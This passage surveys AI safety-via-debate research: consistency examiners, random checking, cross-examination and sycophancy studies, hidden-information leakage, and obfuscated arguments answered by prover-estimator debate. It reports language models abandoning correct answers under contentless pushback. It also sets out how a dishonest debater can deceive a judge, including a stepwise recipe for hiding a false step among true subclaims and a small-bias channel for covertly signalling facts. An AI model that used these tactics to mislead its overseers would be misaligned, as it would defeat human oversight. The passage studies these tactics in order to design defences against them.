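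3. A language model turns the statements into a yes-or-no question. The pattern they form, and whether they contain a negation, determine which reply would be consistent with the explanation.
4. It puts the question to the original model and checks whether the reply matches the expected one.

In one example, one guest at a charity dinner is donating items for auction and another is handing out flyers, and the question is who is giving. The model explained that the first guest was giving items and the second was giving information, then chose the second guest. The examiner asked whether "the first guest was donating items" implied "donating items is giving items", and expected a yes.

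The examiner also produced the question "Is donating items giving?" from the same explanation, and this time it expected a no. A model can't sensibly give both expected replies. The problem arose because the model's explanation pointed to one guest while its answer named the other. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect this kind of mismatch, so it generated questions based on it.

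The method was tested on 20 explanations, all written by one older model, Flan-UL2. Three people graded each question, which earned full marks if it was coherent, could be answered yes or no, might reveal a contradiction and came with the right expected reply. The best version of the examiner earned full marks on 18 of 40 questions (45.0%). When a language model wrote the questions and expected replies on its own, the best result was 23 of 60 (38.3%). These samples are too small to show that one method writes good questions more often.

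The difference in bad questions is more convincing. The examiner produced a question that scored below full marks in 25% of its attempts, compared with 55% for the language model alone. The examiner more often produced no question (30% against 7%), but a program can detect a missing question much more easily than a poor one.

Villa and colleagues graded the questions but didn't test whether the replies exposed false claims or helped a judge. They also note that a model may contradict itself simply because its output is partly random.

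The judge would have little to read, because a program can compare the replies and pass on only the mismatches. But about a third of the best examiner's questions got less than full marks, so many of those mismatches could be false alarms.

The examiner also misses what the explanation leaves out. In the ice-cube debate, it would miss the misleading framework, because the debater will affirm each true statement whenever asked and the explanation never mentions the ice above the waterline. A debater can also give the examiner less to ask about by writing a shorter explanation. Villa and colleagues found that explanations with more sentences tended to yield better questions, though none of theirs had more than four.

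The examiner is also hard to train. If it is rewarded for every contradiction it finds, it will learn to ask confusing questions that make truthful debaters contradict themselves, but without a reward it has no incentive to look as hard as an opponent would. A sensible compromise is to send its findings to the opposing debater, who can discard the false alarms and decide whether to use one of its own arguments on a real contradiction.

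### Accepting a claim only after it passes enough checks

When there is no opponent, a person deciding whether to believe a model needs to choose questions in a way the model can't influence. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose checking randomly chosen details and accepting the claim only if enough of them pass.

Their example is a conference organiser whose model has drawn up a schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before the conversation begins, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as Lee's keynote not overlapping with Lee's panel. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random and asks the model for the relevant entries. The check passes only if those entries match the original records and the requirement holds. If Lee's sessions overlap and the organiser picks that requirement, no reply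 from the model can make the check pass.

With 20 requirements and one conflict, a random check finds the conflict one time in 20, so a bad schedule passes each check with a probability of at most 95%. The organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1 and divides it by 0.95 after each pass. To limit the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, the organiser accepts only when the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%. The organiser rejects the schedule if it fails a check or if the rounds run out first.

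Reaching a score of 20 takes 59 passed checks, so the organiser would do better to check each of the 20 requirements once. Random checking saves work only when a false claim would fail a large share of the possible checks.

Multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers) is such a case. Freivalds' check is a shortcut that tests a claimed product using randomly chosen numbers. A wrong product fails each check at least half the time, so it has at most a 1 in 32 chance (about 3.1%) of passing five independent checks, however large the matrices are.

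People also make mistakes when they check. If *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* is the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly, a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The person divides the score by this number, which is larger than *q*, so each pass counts for less. An organiser who checks correctly 95% of the time needs 62 passes instead of 59.

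The problem is worse for true claims, because a single error can cause a rejection. Over 62 rounds, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule falls to 0.95⁶², or about 4%, even if the model always supplies the right entries.

Zhang and colleagues work out when several small checks are better than one big one. In their matrix example, the aim is to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time. Five random checks meet both targets, accepting a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91.1% of the time. A person who multiplies the matrices directly with the same total effort misses the first target, at 6.2%. These figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is for a person. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, it also meets both targets.

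An organiser may want to follow up on something suspicious instead of picking at random, but the model can exploit this by writing at length about the room bookings to keep attention away from Lee. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability of a random check in every round, and count only the random part as evidence. If half the rounds are random on average, even a perfectly accurate organiser needs 119 passed rounds to accept the schedule.

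Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulations, with a second language model asking the questions instead of a person. The answers that model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

An opponent who has noticed that Lee is double-booked in the schedule can settle the matter with one question, while random checking needs dozens. This is the main reason to leave most of the questions to the opponent. But random checks keep their guarantee even if nobody has noticed the conflict, and a judge in a debate can use them to look for errors that nobody has noticed. Suppose that ten claims have gone unchallenged. The judge can pick one at random and require the debater who made it to support it. If one of the ten is false, the judge has only a one in ten chance of picking it and must then recognise that its support is bad, but neither debater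 can steer the judge away from it.

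## Protecting truthful debaters from hostile questions

The rules that stop a dishonest debater from evading questions also apply to the truthful one. A dishonest debater can press its opponent on every claim, word its questions to confuse and choose which answers the judge sees. The truthful debater may then give up a correct answer, or seem to contradict itself when it hasn't changed its mind.

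### What cross-examination does to truthful witnesses

*Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews research on child witnesses. Most of the experiments it covers suggest that cross-examination can cause problems even for witnesses who are telling the truth, though many lawyers believe it doesn't, according to the review.

In a study published in 2003, Zajac and Hayne took five- and six-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. Six weeks later, an interviewer asked the children to describe the visit and then asked four yes-or-no questions. Eight months after that, the children watched a video of the interview, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. For example, a child who remembered trying on handcuffs first confirmed this, then was asked a series of leading or confusing questions about it. Finally, the interviewer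 gave a reason for not believing the child, such as that somebody had told the child to say it.

Of these children, 85% changed at least one answer and 33% changed all four. They were as likely to change correct answers as incorrect ones, and their final accuracy was no better than guessing, even among children whose first answers had all been correct. Children aged nine and ten did better in a repeat of the experiment, but they still changed 43% of their correct answers.

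Adults change their answers under cross-examination too. In Valentine and Maras's *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011), people watched a video of a mock crime. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined them and tried to change their testimony on four points. Nobody changed their testimony on all four, but 73% changed at least one answer, and accuracy fell by 26%.

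O'Neill and Zajac compared children who were cross-examined with children who were asked the original questions a second time. Accuracy fell in both groups, but several times more after cross-examination.

Cross-examination can also expose lies. In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, some children had been coached to report wrongdoing they hadn't seen, or to deny wrongdoing they had seen. These children told the truth more often under cross-examination than when the plain questions were repeated. But cross-examination also led uncoached children to withdraw true accusations.

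Cross-examination can reduce accuracy even when it changes a larger share of wrong answers than right ones. In a later experiment, 151 adults changed 53% of their wrong answers under cross-examination and 32% of their right ones. Because about three-quarters of their original answers were right, they corrected 369 answers but made 724 right answers wrong. Questions containing "not", such as "Is it not right that the lockers were blue?", caused many of the errors. Leading questions did no measurable harm, possibly because so many odd questions had made people suspicious.

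### Which of these problems an AI debater shares

Forgetting can't explain most of the damage that cross-examination did to children's accuracy. Righarts and colleagues, whose work the review describes, cross-examined some children within three days of their first interview and others after eight months, and accuracy fell about equally in both groups. A saved copy of a debater has the debate up to that point in front of it, whereas the children had to remember a visit, but this advantage helps less than one might expect.

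Fatigue matters less for saved copies of a debater, since each new question can go to a copy that hasn't faced the earlier ones. But a follow-up goes to the copy that gave the previous answer, so a questioner with unlimited follow-ups can wear that copy down and quote its final answer. One or two follow-ups should be enough to clear up a vague reply.

The original answer is also easier to recover in an AI debate. When a new interviewer asked the children the plain questions again a week later, their accuracy returned to its earlier level. They still remembered what had happened and had only been talked out of saying so. A debate system can put the plain question to a fresh copy of the debater at once. If the copy repeats the original answer, the judge has reason to blame the questioning for the change.

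A copy that must choose between "yes" and "no" may still answer a question it has misread, as child witnesses do. Children in real trials seldom asked for clarification and often answered questions that made no sense. In one experiment, when children thought they had understood a question phrased as a lawyer would phrase it, they were right only 54% of the time.

Letting a witness correct the questioner helps. In *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules*, children were 85% accurate when interviewers questioned them properly and 59% accurate when the questions were suggestive. Under suggestive questions, children who corrected the interviewer tended to be more accurate, while those who gave replies such as "I don't know" tended to be less accurate. This is a correlation, but it supports letting a debater say what is wrong with a question, not just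 decline to answer it.

### Language models that give up correct answers

Language models often defer to users, as children often defer to adults. Researchers call this behavior in models sycophancy and trace it partly to training on human ratings, which reward agreement.

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured how a simple challenge affects a model's answers. In the "FlipFlop" experiment, a model answered a question with a fixed set of possible answers, such as whether an argument was valid. A simulated user then expressed doubt without giving any evidence, and the model could keep or change its answer. Across 67,640 such conversations, the ten models tested changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

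The better models of the time changed fewer answers, but questioning still made them less accurate. GPT-4 changed about 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. About 88% of its initial answers were right, so at those rates it would change about 92 right answers and only about 35 wrong ones in every 1,000.

The wording of the challenge strongly affected accuracy. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" reduced it by 7 points on average, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" reduced it by 23. Claiming that a teacher had called the answer wrong reduced it by almost as much. A debate designer can therefore remove some of the pressure by banning questions that state the questioner's own opinion or cite an authority without evidence.

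When an early version of Anthropic's Claude changed its verdict on whether an argument was logically valid, about 94% of the changes were from "invalid" to "valid". An opponent who knew this could get a debater to withdraw a correct objection by challenging it without a real argument.

Newer models can be much steadier under challenge. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) challenged nine models that reason at length before answering. Eight were significantly more consistent than OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and most averaged 95% to 99% accuracy over the repeated challenges. Small models vary widely. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback with no content changed 0.8% of one model's answers, 10.7% of another's and 38.6% of a third's. Because models differ this much, a designer has to measure the rate for the model that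 will debate.

*Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but did not get them to correct wrong ones, a benefit that might have justified the risk. Asking the model again did not correct wrong answers either.

Opponents in a debate usually offer arguments as well as doubt. *Who Flips?* (2026) describes work by Kim and Khashabi, who found that models often gave in to a counterargument in conversation even when they could pick the correct response from two shown side by side. More detailed rebuttals could make them give in more. If a debater changes its answer after a long rebuttal, the system could show both answers side by side to a fresh copy of the debater, without saying which one the opponent prefers.

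The model's reasoning can also reveal a false retreat. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested models with eight challenges in a row, none of which offered new evidence. In one example, a model was asked "Are you sure?" about where tonsillar tissue is found. Its private reasoning kept the right answer, C, but it answered D. If the system saves the reasoning, it can flag such a mismatch, although a dishonest debater could learn to write reasoning that suits its aims.

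Telling the model not to defer may help a little. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), this instruction raised Qwen's share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points when a user had stated a false belief. Laban and colleagues got a larger effect by training a small model on invented conversations, which removed about 60% of the loss in accuracy.

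These experiments tested models trained to be helpful to users, whereas debate training rewards winning. A debater that loses after abandoning a true claim has a strong reason to stop abandoning true claims. It may also learn never to concede anything, and no experiment described here shows what balance would result. The old habit of agreeing is most dangerous early in training, before the reward has had much effect. The judge accepts whatever both debaters agree on, so a single mistaken "yes" can lead the judge to accept a false claim.

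### Contradictions that mean nothing

A truthful debater can seem inconsistent even if it holds firm under pressure, because its copies sometimes interpret a question differently. One reader of Barnes and colleagues' rules suggested letting a challenger win whenever a debater and its partner answer a yes-or-no question differently, but truthful debaters could lose under this rule. For example, the challenger could ask whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it, and two honest people might well disagree.

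A challenger can get two copies of a truthful debater to disagree by asking enough ordinary questions. If each copy independently gives a stray answer to 5% of yes-or-no questions, the chance that exactly one of them strays on a given question, and so that they disagree, is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%. Over 20 questions, the chance of at least one disagreement is 1 − 0.905²⁰, or about 86%.

| Stray answers per copy | Two copies disagree on one question | At least once in 5 questions | At least once in 20 questions |
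|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 39% | 86% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

If one contradiction between copies of a debater decided the debate, an opponent with no case could win 86% of the time by asking 20 questions about anything. A more reliable model would contradict itself less often, but the questioner will look for questions with no settled answer. For example, copies of a careful model might split evenly on whether viruses are alive. Four unrelated questions like that would produce at least one disagreement 94% of the time.

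Free-text answers create a further problem because two copies may use different words for the same thing, such as "dog" and "canine". Whether the difference matters depends on the argument, so somebody has to compare the meanings.

### Challenges called for tactical reasons

A debater with a 10% chance of winning on the merits gains from any challenge that succeeds more than 10% of the time, whether or not it believes its opponent has been inconsistent. Saved copies remove the blind guessing that was possible with two-person teams, but the incentive remains if a contradiction ends the debate.

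The safer rule is to treat a contradiction as evidence about the disputed claim. If copies disagree about whether "the iceberg" includes the air inside it, the judge can use this to decide whether the displacement argument works, but a disagreement about viruses is not evidence about the iceberg. Applying this rule takes more effort than giving an automatic verdict, because the judge has to see how the answer bears on the claim.

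To prevent abuse, a limit on challenges needs to give each team its own allowance. One reader pointed out that if the two teams share a single challenge per debate, a dishonest team should use it as early as possible so that the honest team can't.

The same reader noticed that a challenge could be used to pass messages. The rules let the challenger's partner read the whole debate, so a confused debater could call a challenge just to get the partner's fresh view. For AI debaters, the system can prevent this by sending the questioner only the answers and never giving the challenger's side extra advice through a challenge.

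In debates between people, a losing debater can stall by repeatedly returning to earlier rounds. To prevent this, the designer could make debaters write down the answer they expect before asking a question, and let them go back only when the real answer differs. But a debater who wants to go back can deliberately predict the wrong answer. A fixed limit on returns is harder to abuse, though an honest debater who has used them all may be unable to clear up a later misunderstanding.

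### Safeguards against bad questions

An opponent's questions should bear on the dispute. The system can check this by making the questioner state, before seeing the answer, which claim it would attack after each possible reply. In the iceberg debate, the questioner can say that it will dispute the conclusion if "the iceberg" means only the ice, and the claim about sinking if the phrase includes the air. The answer to a question about falling trees would not affect which claim it attacks. The system should hide the questioner's plan from the copy being questioned.

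This would rule out some useful exploratory questions, and a dishonest debater could call every damaging question irrelevant. The judge should therefore consider relevance only for exchanges a debater wants to quote, and should see the questioner's stated plan beside the quotation.

#### Asking more copies and showing the count

The judge would learn more from a count of all the copies' answers than from the one answer the questioner chooses to quote. If 19 of 20 copies give the same meaning, the other answer is probably a mistake, while a split of 12 to 8 suggests that the debater hasn't committed to a meaning.

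The designer has to decide how large the minority of differing answers must be before it counts as a contradiction. The table compares a truthful debater whose copies give a stray answer 5% of the time with a debater whose copies choose one meaning 60% of the time and another 40%. Each question goes to 20 copies.

| Smallest minority that counts | Truthful debater flagged on one question | Truthful debater flagged at least once in 20 questions | Switching debater caught on one question |
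|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy | 64% | Nearly always | Nearly always |
| 3 copies | 7.5% | 79% | 99.6% |
| 5 copies | 0.26% | 5% | 95% |
| 7 copies | 0.003% | 0.07% | 74% |

A minimum of five looks like a reasonable compromise. Many debaters who give a second meaning only 20% of the time will still pass, but they have largely committed to the first meaning. If one of them relies on the second meaning later, its opponent can show the judge that most copies gave the first.

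Using 20 copies instead of two takes ten times as much computing, though the judge reads only one extra line. The system should take the count and the quoted answer from its own log, so that the opponent can't invent or trim a quotation. It should also show how many questions the opponent asked in total, because one contradiction means less after 50 attempts than after two.

The calculation assumes that copies make mistakes independently. A badly worded question can mislead all 20 copies in the same way, and the count will then make the mistake look like a firm commitment.

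#### Rewording and reversing the question

Asking the same question in different words helps to catch a misreading shared by all copies of the debater. The system could give half the copies the questioner's wording and the other half a plain version. If the two groups disagree, the wording is a likely cause, and the judge shouldn't treat the difference as a lie.

Reversing the question for one partner can catch a dishonest pair who always answer "yes". One reader suggested sometimes asking one partner whether the animal is a dog and the other whether it is *not* a dog, so that two "yes" answers would contradict each other.

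This works only if the partners can't tell which version is the reversed one. It also limits the questioner to questions that can be cleanly reversed. The experiments with adult witnesses give a reason to avoid "not", so a better pair would be "Does the water level fall?" and "Does the water level stay the same or rise?" A truthful model that tends to agree may still say "yes" to both. If the two answers conflict, the model should get a plainer question before anyone treats the conflict as evidence of dishonesty.

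#### Charging for questions

A small penalty for each question discourages fishing for mistakes, but only if false contradictions are rare. Suppose a contradiction would raise a losing debater's chance of winning by 50 percentage points, and each question lowers the questioner's chance by one point. If any disagreement between two copies counts as a contradiction, a random question is worth about 4.8 points to the questioner (9.5% of 50), so it will keep asking. If a contradiction requires a minority of at least five in 20, the same question is worth about 0.13 points, and asking it loses points on average. An honest questioner facing a debater who switches between meanings gains about 47 points from the right question, far more than the penalty.

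Deducting points for each question most hurts honest debaters who need many questions to untangle a long argument. At one point each, 20 questions would take away a fifth of a 100-point score. The system could return the points when the judge finds an answer useful, but the judge would then also have to decide which answers were useful.

#### A chance to explain

A truthful debater should be able to answer an apparent contradiction, since one sentence can often show that two copies of the debater read a word differently. But the current debater knows which meaning would help it, so its explanation may be self-serving.

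A copy of the debater saved at the time of the original statement can explain the contradiction instead. The system shows this copy both answers, but none of the later debate, and prompts it to say which answer it meant and why the other copy might have differed. The saved copy can tell that something has gone wrong, but it can't tell which answer would help its side. The judge has to read one more short reply, so the system should request it only when a debater tries to rely on the contradiction.

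### Accurate answers that disclose too much

These safeguards help a truthful debater show that its answers are accurate, but a debater can also use accurate answers to tell the judge things that are irrelevant to the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage can choose evidence that both proves the bridge is unsafe and suggests that cause. Everything it says can be true, and its opponent may have no reason to object, because the cause doesn't affect who wins.

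The paper illustrates this with a program that must find a marked entry in a list with two halves. Four entries are marked, three in one half and one in the other, and any of them is a correct answer. A program that picks among them at random will return one from the fuller half three times out of four, so someone who sees only the correct answer learns something about where the other marked entries are. A program that can choose where to look first can also send a deliberate signal by favouring one half, and its answer will still be correct.

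The paper's version of cross-examination concerns the stated probability of each step in a computation. Both debaters estimate these probabilities from random samples, so the rules have to tolerate small differences. For the steadiest computations the proof covers, an honest cross-examiner disputes a report when the two estimates differ by at least 1/300. A debater can therefore add a bias of just under 1/2,400 to every report when a hidden fact is true and subtract it when the fact is false. The debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the computation outputs a 1.

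The judge sees the bits drawn with these probabilities, so over many rounds the slight excess of ones or zeros reveals the hidden fact. The disclosed information grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds times the square of the bias. With a bias of 1/2,400, that product doesn't reach 1 until about 5.8 million rounds, so this channel would reveal very little in a debate of a few dozen statements. The choice of evidence in the bridge debate is a more practical worry, since one well-chosen fact can be enough.

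As a partial remedy, the paper lets the cross-examiner challenge a pattern of small errors over several rounds. A bias too small to notice in one report shows up in the average of many, because random errors tend to cancel out and leave the steady bias. A window of 256 rounds catches the 1/2,400 bias, and a debater using that bias then wins with probability at most 1/150. However, the judge has to check many reports instead of one, and the truthful debater's guaranteed chance of winning a debate it should win falls from two-thirds to three-fifths.

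The check can still miss smaller biases, and it does not address selective evidence in ordinary language. The paper suggests restricting who can read the transcript, shortening the debate or having debaters report less precise probabilities, and it warns that each change needs its own analysis. Shorter debates and rounded probabilities also make it harder for an honest debater to expose an error, and a restricted transcript is harder for outsiders to audit.

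## Handling arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

The rules so far work best for an honest debater who knows which step of the opposing argument is false. But by December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument containing an error that even the dishonest debater couldn't find, and they had no rule that prevented this.

A debater with such an obfuscated argument can answer every question directly, commit to one meaning for each phrase and stand by its saved copies' answers. Nearly all of its answers are true, and cross-examination can't expose the false one because the saved copies can't identify it either.

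### A recipe for hiding an error from everyone

Barnes and Christiano describe roughly how to build an obfuscated argument:

1. Take the answer that needs defending, whether or not it is true.
2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the subclaim sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that anyone who assumes it can use it to support the answer.
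4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Defend each of those two claims in the same way, and carry on.

If the answer is wrong, either the subclaim is false or it doesn't imply the answer. The debater shouldn't choose a subclaim it knows is false, because the opponent is a copy of it and would know that too. But if the debater chooses a subclaim it thinks is 50% likely to be true, neither of them can tell whether the error is in the subclaim or in the implication. Repeating this step hides the error among more claims.

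Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is famously hard to split into its prime factors. Suppose the question is whether it has any, apart from itself. A quick mathematical test shows that it does, without revealing what they are. The honest debater reports the result and proves in two steps that the test is reliable: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test always identifies such numbers correctly. The dishonest debater picks a number X and offers two steps of its own:

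1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these is false, and the dishonest debater chooses X so that both seem equally doubtful. The honest debater can only reply that it doesn't know which one is wrong. If it could always tell, it could find a factor by making about a thousand correct choices in a row, and nobody knows an efficient way to find one.

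The dishonest debater can also claim that one of the honest proof's two steps is wrong but that it can't tell which. The judge then has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it contains a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could argue that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so the dishonest debater's failure to find one is evidence that there isn't one. They were less hopeful about physics. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument that looked honest for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments in physics were also long. One had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. But Barnes and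 Christiano hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors in the obfuscated arguments.

### Four subclaims, one of them false

An example from formal logic doesn't depend on anyone's impression of what experts can find. Let F be any false claim, and let A, B and C be unrelated statements, each with a 50% chance of being true. A could be that the first of three hidden coins shows heads, B that the second does, and C that the third does. In logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false.

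The dishonest debater supports F by claiming that A is true and that A implies F. It uses B to split the first claim into two subclaims, and C to split the second.

| Subclaim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| B implies A | A is false and B is true |
| If B implies A, then A is true | A and B are both false |
| C implies that A implies F | A and C are both true |
| If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F | A is true and C is false |

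The conditions in the right-hand column cover every possible result without overlapping, and each has a 25% chance. So exactly one of the four subclaims is false, and nobody can say which without looking under the cups. The debater can split all four again using new coins, which gives eight subclaims, one of them false. After ten levels of splitting there are 1,024 subclaims, and 1,023 of them are true.

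### Why narrowing turns into guessing

If one of an argument's 1,024 steps is false and the honest debater has to guess which half to dispute each time, it must guess right ten times in a row to reach the false step. That happens in only one debate out of 1,024. In the others, it disputes a true subclaim, and a competent judge rules against the honest debater. The liar therefore wins 99.9% of debates even though the judge makes no mistakes.

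Repeating the debate doesn't help much. The judge would need about 3,070 debates for a 95% chance of reaching the false step, and could check all 1,024 steps instead. Training on the verdicts would also reward the obfuscated argument almost every time.

The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments can also be long and can fail because of a single error. If the judge sided with whoever said that there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest debater could defeat any true argument by saying so.

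One reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater next argue that the opposing argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but an expert's reasons for suspecting this may be hard to defend in a debate. For example, a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may just feel that one approach will get messy and another won't.

The same gap explains how an honest debater can know the answer and still not find the error. It may have learned the answer from patterns in many examples, using concepts that a layperson doesn't have. In the debate, it has to answer an argument made of small steps that a layperson can follow, and its concepts may not help it check those steps. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can be justifiably 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can write out a step-by-step case for it.

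They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would find any flaw it had. This could be because the argument is short, or because it would take many errors to make it fail.

### Why "I don't know" is the honest answer

A rule that penalizes debaters for saying "I don't know" is especially harmful here. If the honest debater has to guess which of the four subclaims about the coins is false, it will be wrong 75% of the time. With 1,024 subclaims, it will be wrong 99.9% of the time. The penalty falls only on the honest debater, because the dishonest one never has to say "I don't know" and can affirm every subclaim while being right about all but one.

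A rule that treats unanswered claims as accepted is worse. If the honest debater declines to judge the subclaims, they all count as accepted, and the false conclusion follows from them.

The honest debater can still say that each of the four subclaims has a 75% chance of being true and that they can't all be true. If it gives a probability for each subclaim in order, assuming the earlier ones are true, its answers are 75%, 67%, 50% and 0%. These answers are accurate, but the judge has no easy way to confirm the last one. The first three subclaims can all be true together, and whether the fourth can also be true depends on whether F is false, which is the original question.

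Scoring the probabilities helps when the argument is short. Suppose the judge checks one of the four subclaims at random, and the honest debater has said 75% while the dishonest debater has said 99.99%. Under the logarithmic score described earlier, the honest debater leads by 1.74 points on average. With 1,024 subclaims, the honest answer is 99.9%, and the honest debater's average lead shrinks to about 0.0013 points.

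A forced-answer rule should therefore accept a probability as a complete answer, even to "Which of these steps is wrong?", and shouldn't treat a high probability for each step as agreement with the conclusion. This protects the honest debater from the penalty, but the debater still needs different debate rules to win.

### Writing out the whole argument

Another reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate starts. The honest debater could then read the opponent's whole argument and find the unsupported step. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down.

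*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes a protocol of this kind, a version of cross-examination in which one debater writes out every step and the other points to a mistake. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs to do work proportional to T log T, and is significantly more likely to win even against an opponent that can simulate exponentially many steps.

An obfuscated argument of 1,024 steps fails under this rule because checking the steps takes about as much work as writing them. But the debaters can no longer use narrowing to discuss an enormous argument without writing it all out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of an AI system that has written a large piece of software and would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

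### Letting the honest side state its uncertainty

Prover-estimator debate is meant to keep the narrowing without the guessing. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) introduced it to Alignment Forum readers. The prover, Alice, defends an answer and breaks it into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only says how likely the claims are and doesn't have to find the error.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
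2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of answers is.
4. The system works out what Bob's new probabilities imply about the original claim and compares this with his earlier probability. Alice gains points if the difference is in the direction she predicted and loses points if it is in the other direction.
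5. Alice chooses a subclaim as the next topic, and they repeat steps 2 to 5.
6. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities in the comparison.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true and exactly one is false. Together, these statements imply the claim has no chance of being true, which agrees with his earlier answer, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison.

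She then has to pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. Suppose she picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. If a human judges it, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, so her average gain is zero. She would do better if she could find the false subclaim, but the argument is obfuscated because she can't. Bob can now stop her gaining from the argument by being honest about his uncertainty.

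#### Why the breakdown has to be stable

Bob might be the dishonest debater. Suppose Alice defends a true claim that depends on 100 true subclaims, all of them essential. Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 99% chance of being true. This would make Alice's claim false, yet Bob is only one percentage point off on any single subclaim, so Alice gains very little by pursuing any of them.

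To prevent this, the guarantee for an honest Alice requires a stable breakdown. Let ε be the largest chance that any one subclaim's answer is wrong. The breakdown is *ρ-stable* if the chance that the conclusion is wrong is never more than ρ times ε. The claim that needs all 100 subclaims has a ρ of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each subclaim can add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong. If ρ were 4, that chance would be at most 4%.

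The points at stake also grow by a factor of ρ each round. With a ρ of 4 and three levels of subclaims, they rise from 1/256 of a point for the opening answer to 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and finally 1. If Bob starts with a false probability, he must either maintain it until the human judgment or switch to the truth along the way, which creates a difference that Alice can predict. Because the stakes rise, her gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

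#### What the proof guarantees

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves a separate result for each side.

If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has a stable breakdown, she can score at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of levels. This holds against any Bob, however much computing power he has. With ρ = 4 and three levels, she can average at least 1/256.

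If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average score to 1/256 times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. If she answers half the questions correctly, she can therefore average only about 1/512. This limit holds even when her breakdowns are unstable, so fragile or obfuscated arguments don't help her. Bob can shrink the margin by using more computing power.

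A designer can also use these results to monitor training. If Alice's average score stays below the level guaranteed to an honest prover, she either is giving wrong answers or lacks stable breakdowns that she can answer.

The proof requires Bob to do more computation than Alice. The extra amount grows quickly with q, the number of subclaims in each round, because the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q). That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can offer only a few at a time.

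The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions, so she may still get away with a wrong answer to a particular one. It also requires Bob to adapt to her current strategy, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends training Bob several times as often as Alice.

The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, using conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects the definition by using the probability that each subclaim is wrong on its own, so designers should work from that version.

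In an early attempt to train debaters this way, *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used two copies of a small language model, with about a billion parameters, and questions about long reading passages. The debaters settled into uninformative strategies or exploited weaknesses in the estimator. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theoretical incentives and what models can learn in training. But they trained the estimator only to give accurate probabilities, without the zero-sum reward the proof assumes, and such a small model may not be able to play either role well. The result casts doubt on how well the proof predicts training outcomes, but it is weak evidence about larger models.

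### Challenging an argument for being too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a simpler choice. Bob either shows that Alice's breakdown is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks one of her subclaims to pursue.

The designer first sets a limit on sensitivity. In each round, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. She loses if these answers don't together imply the answer she is defending. Bob then calculates the sensitivity of the breakdown. If it is within the limit, he chooses a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the remaining subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

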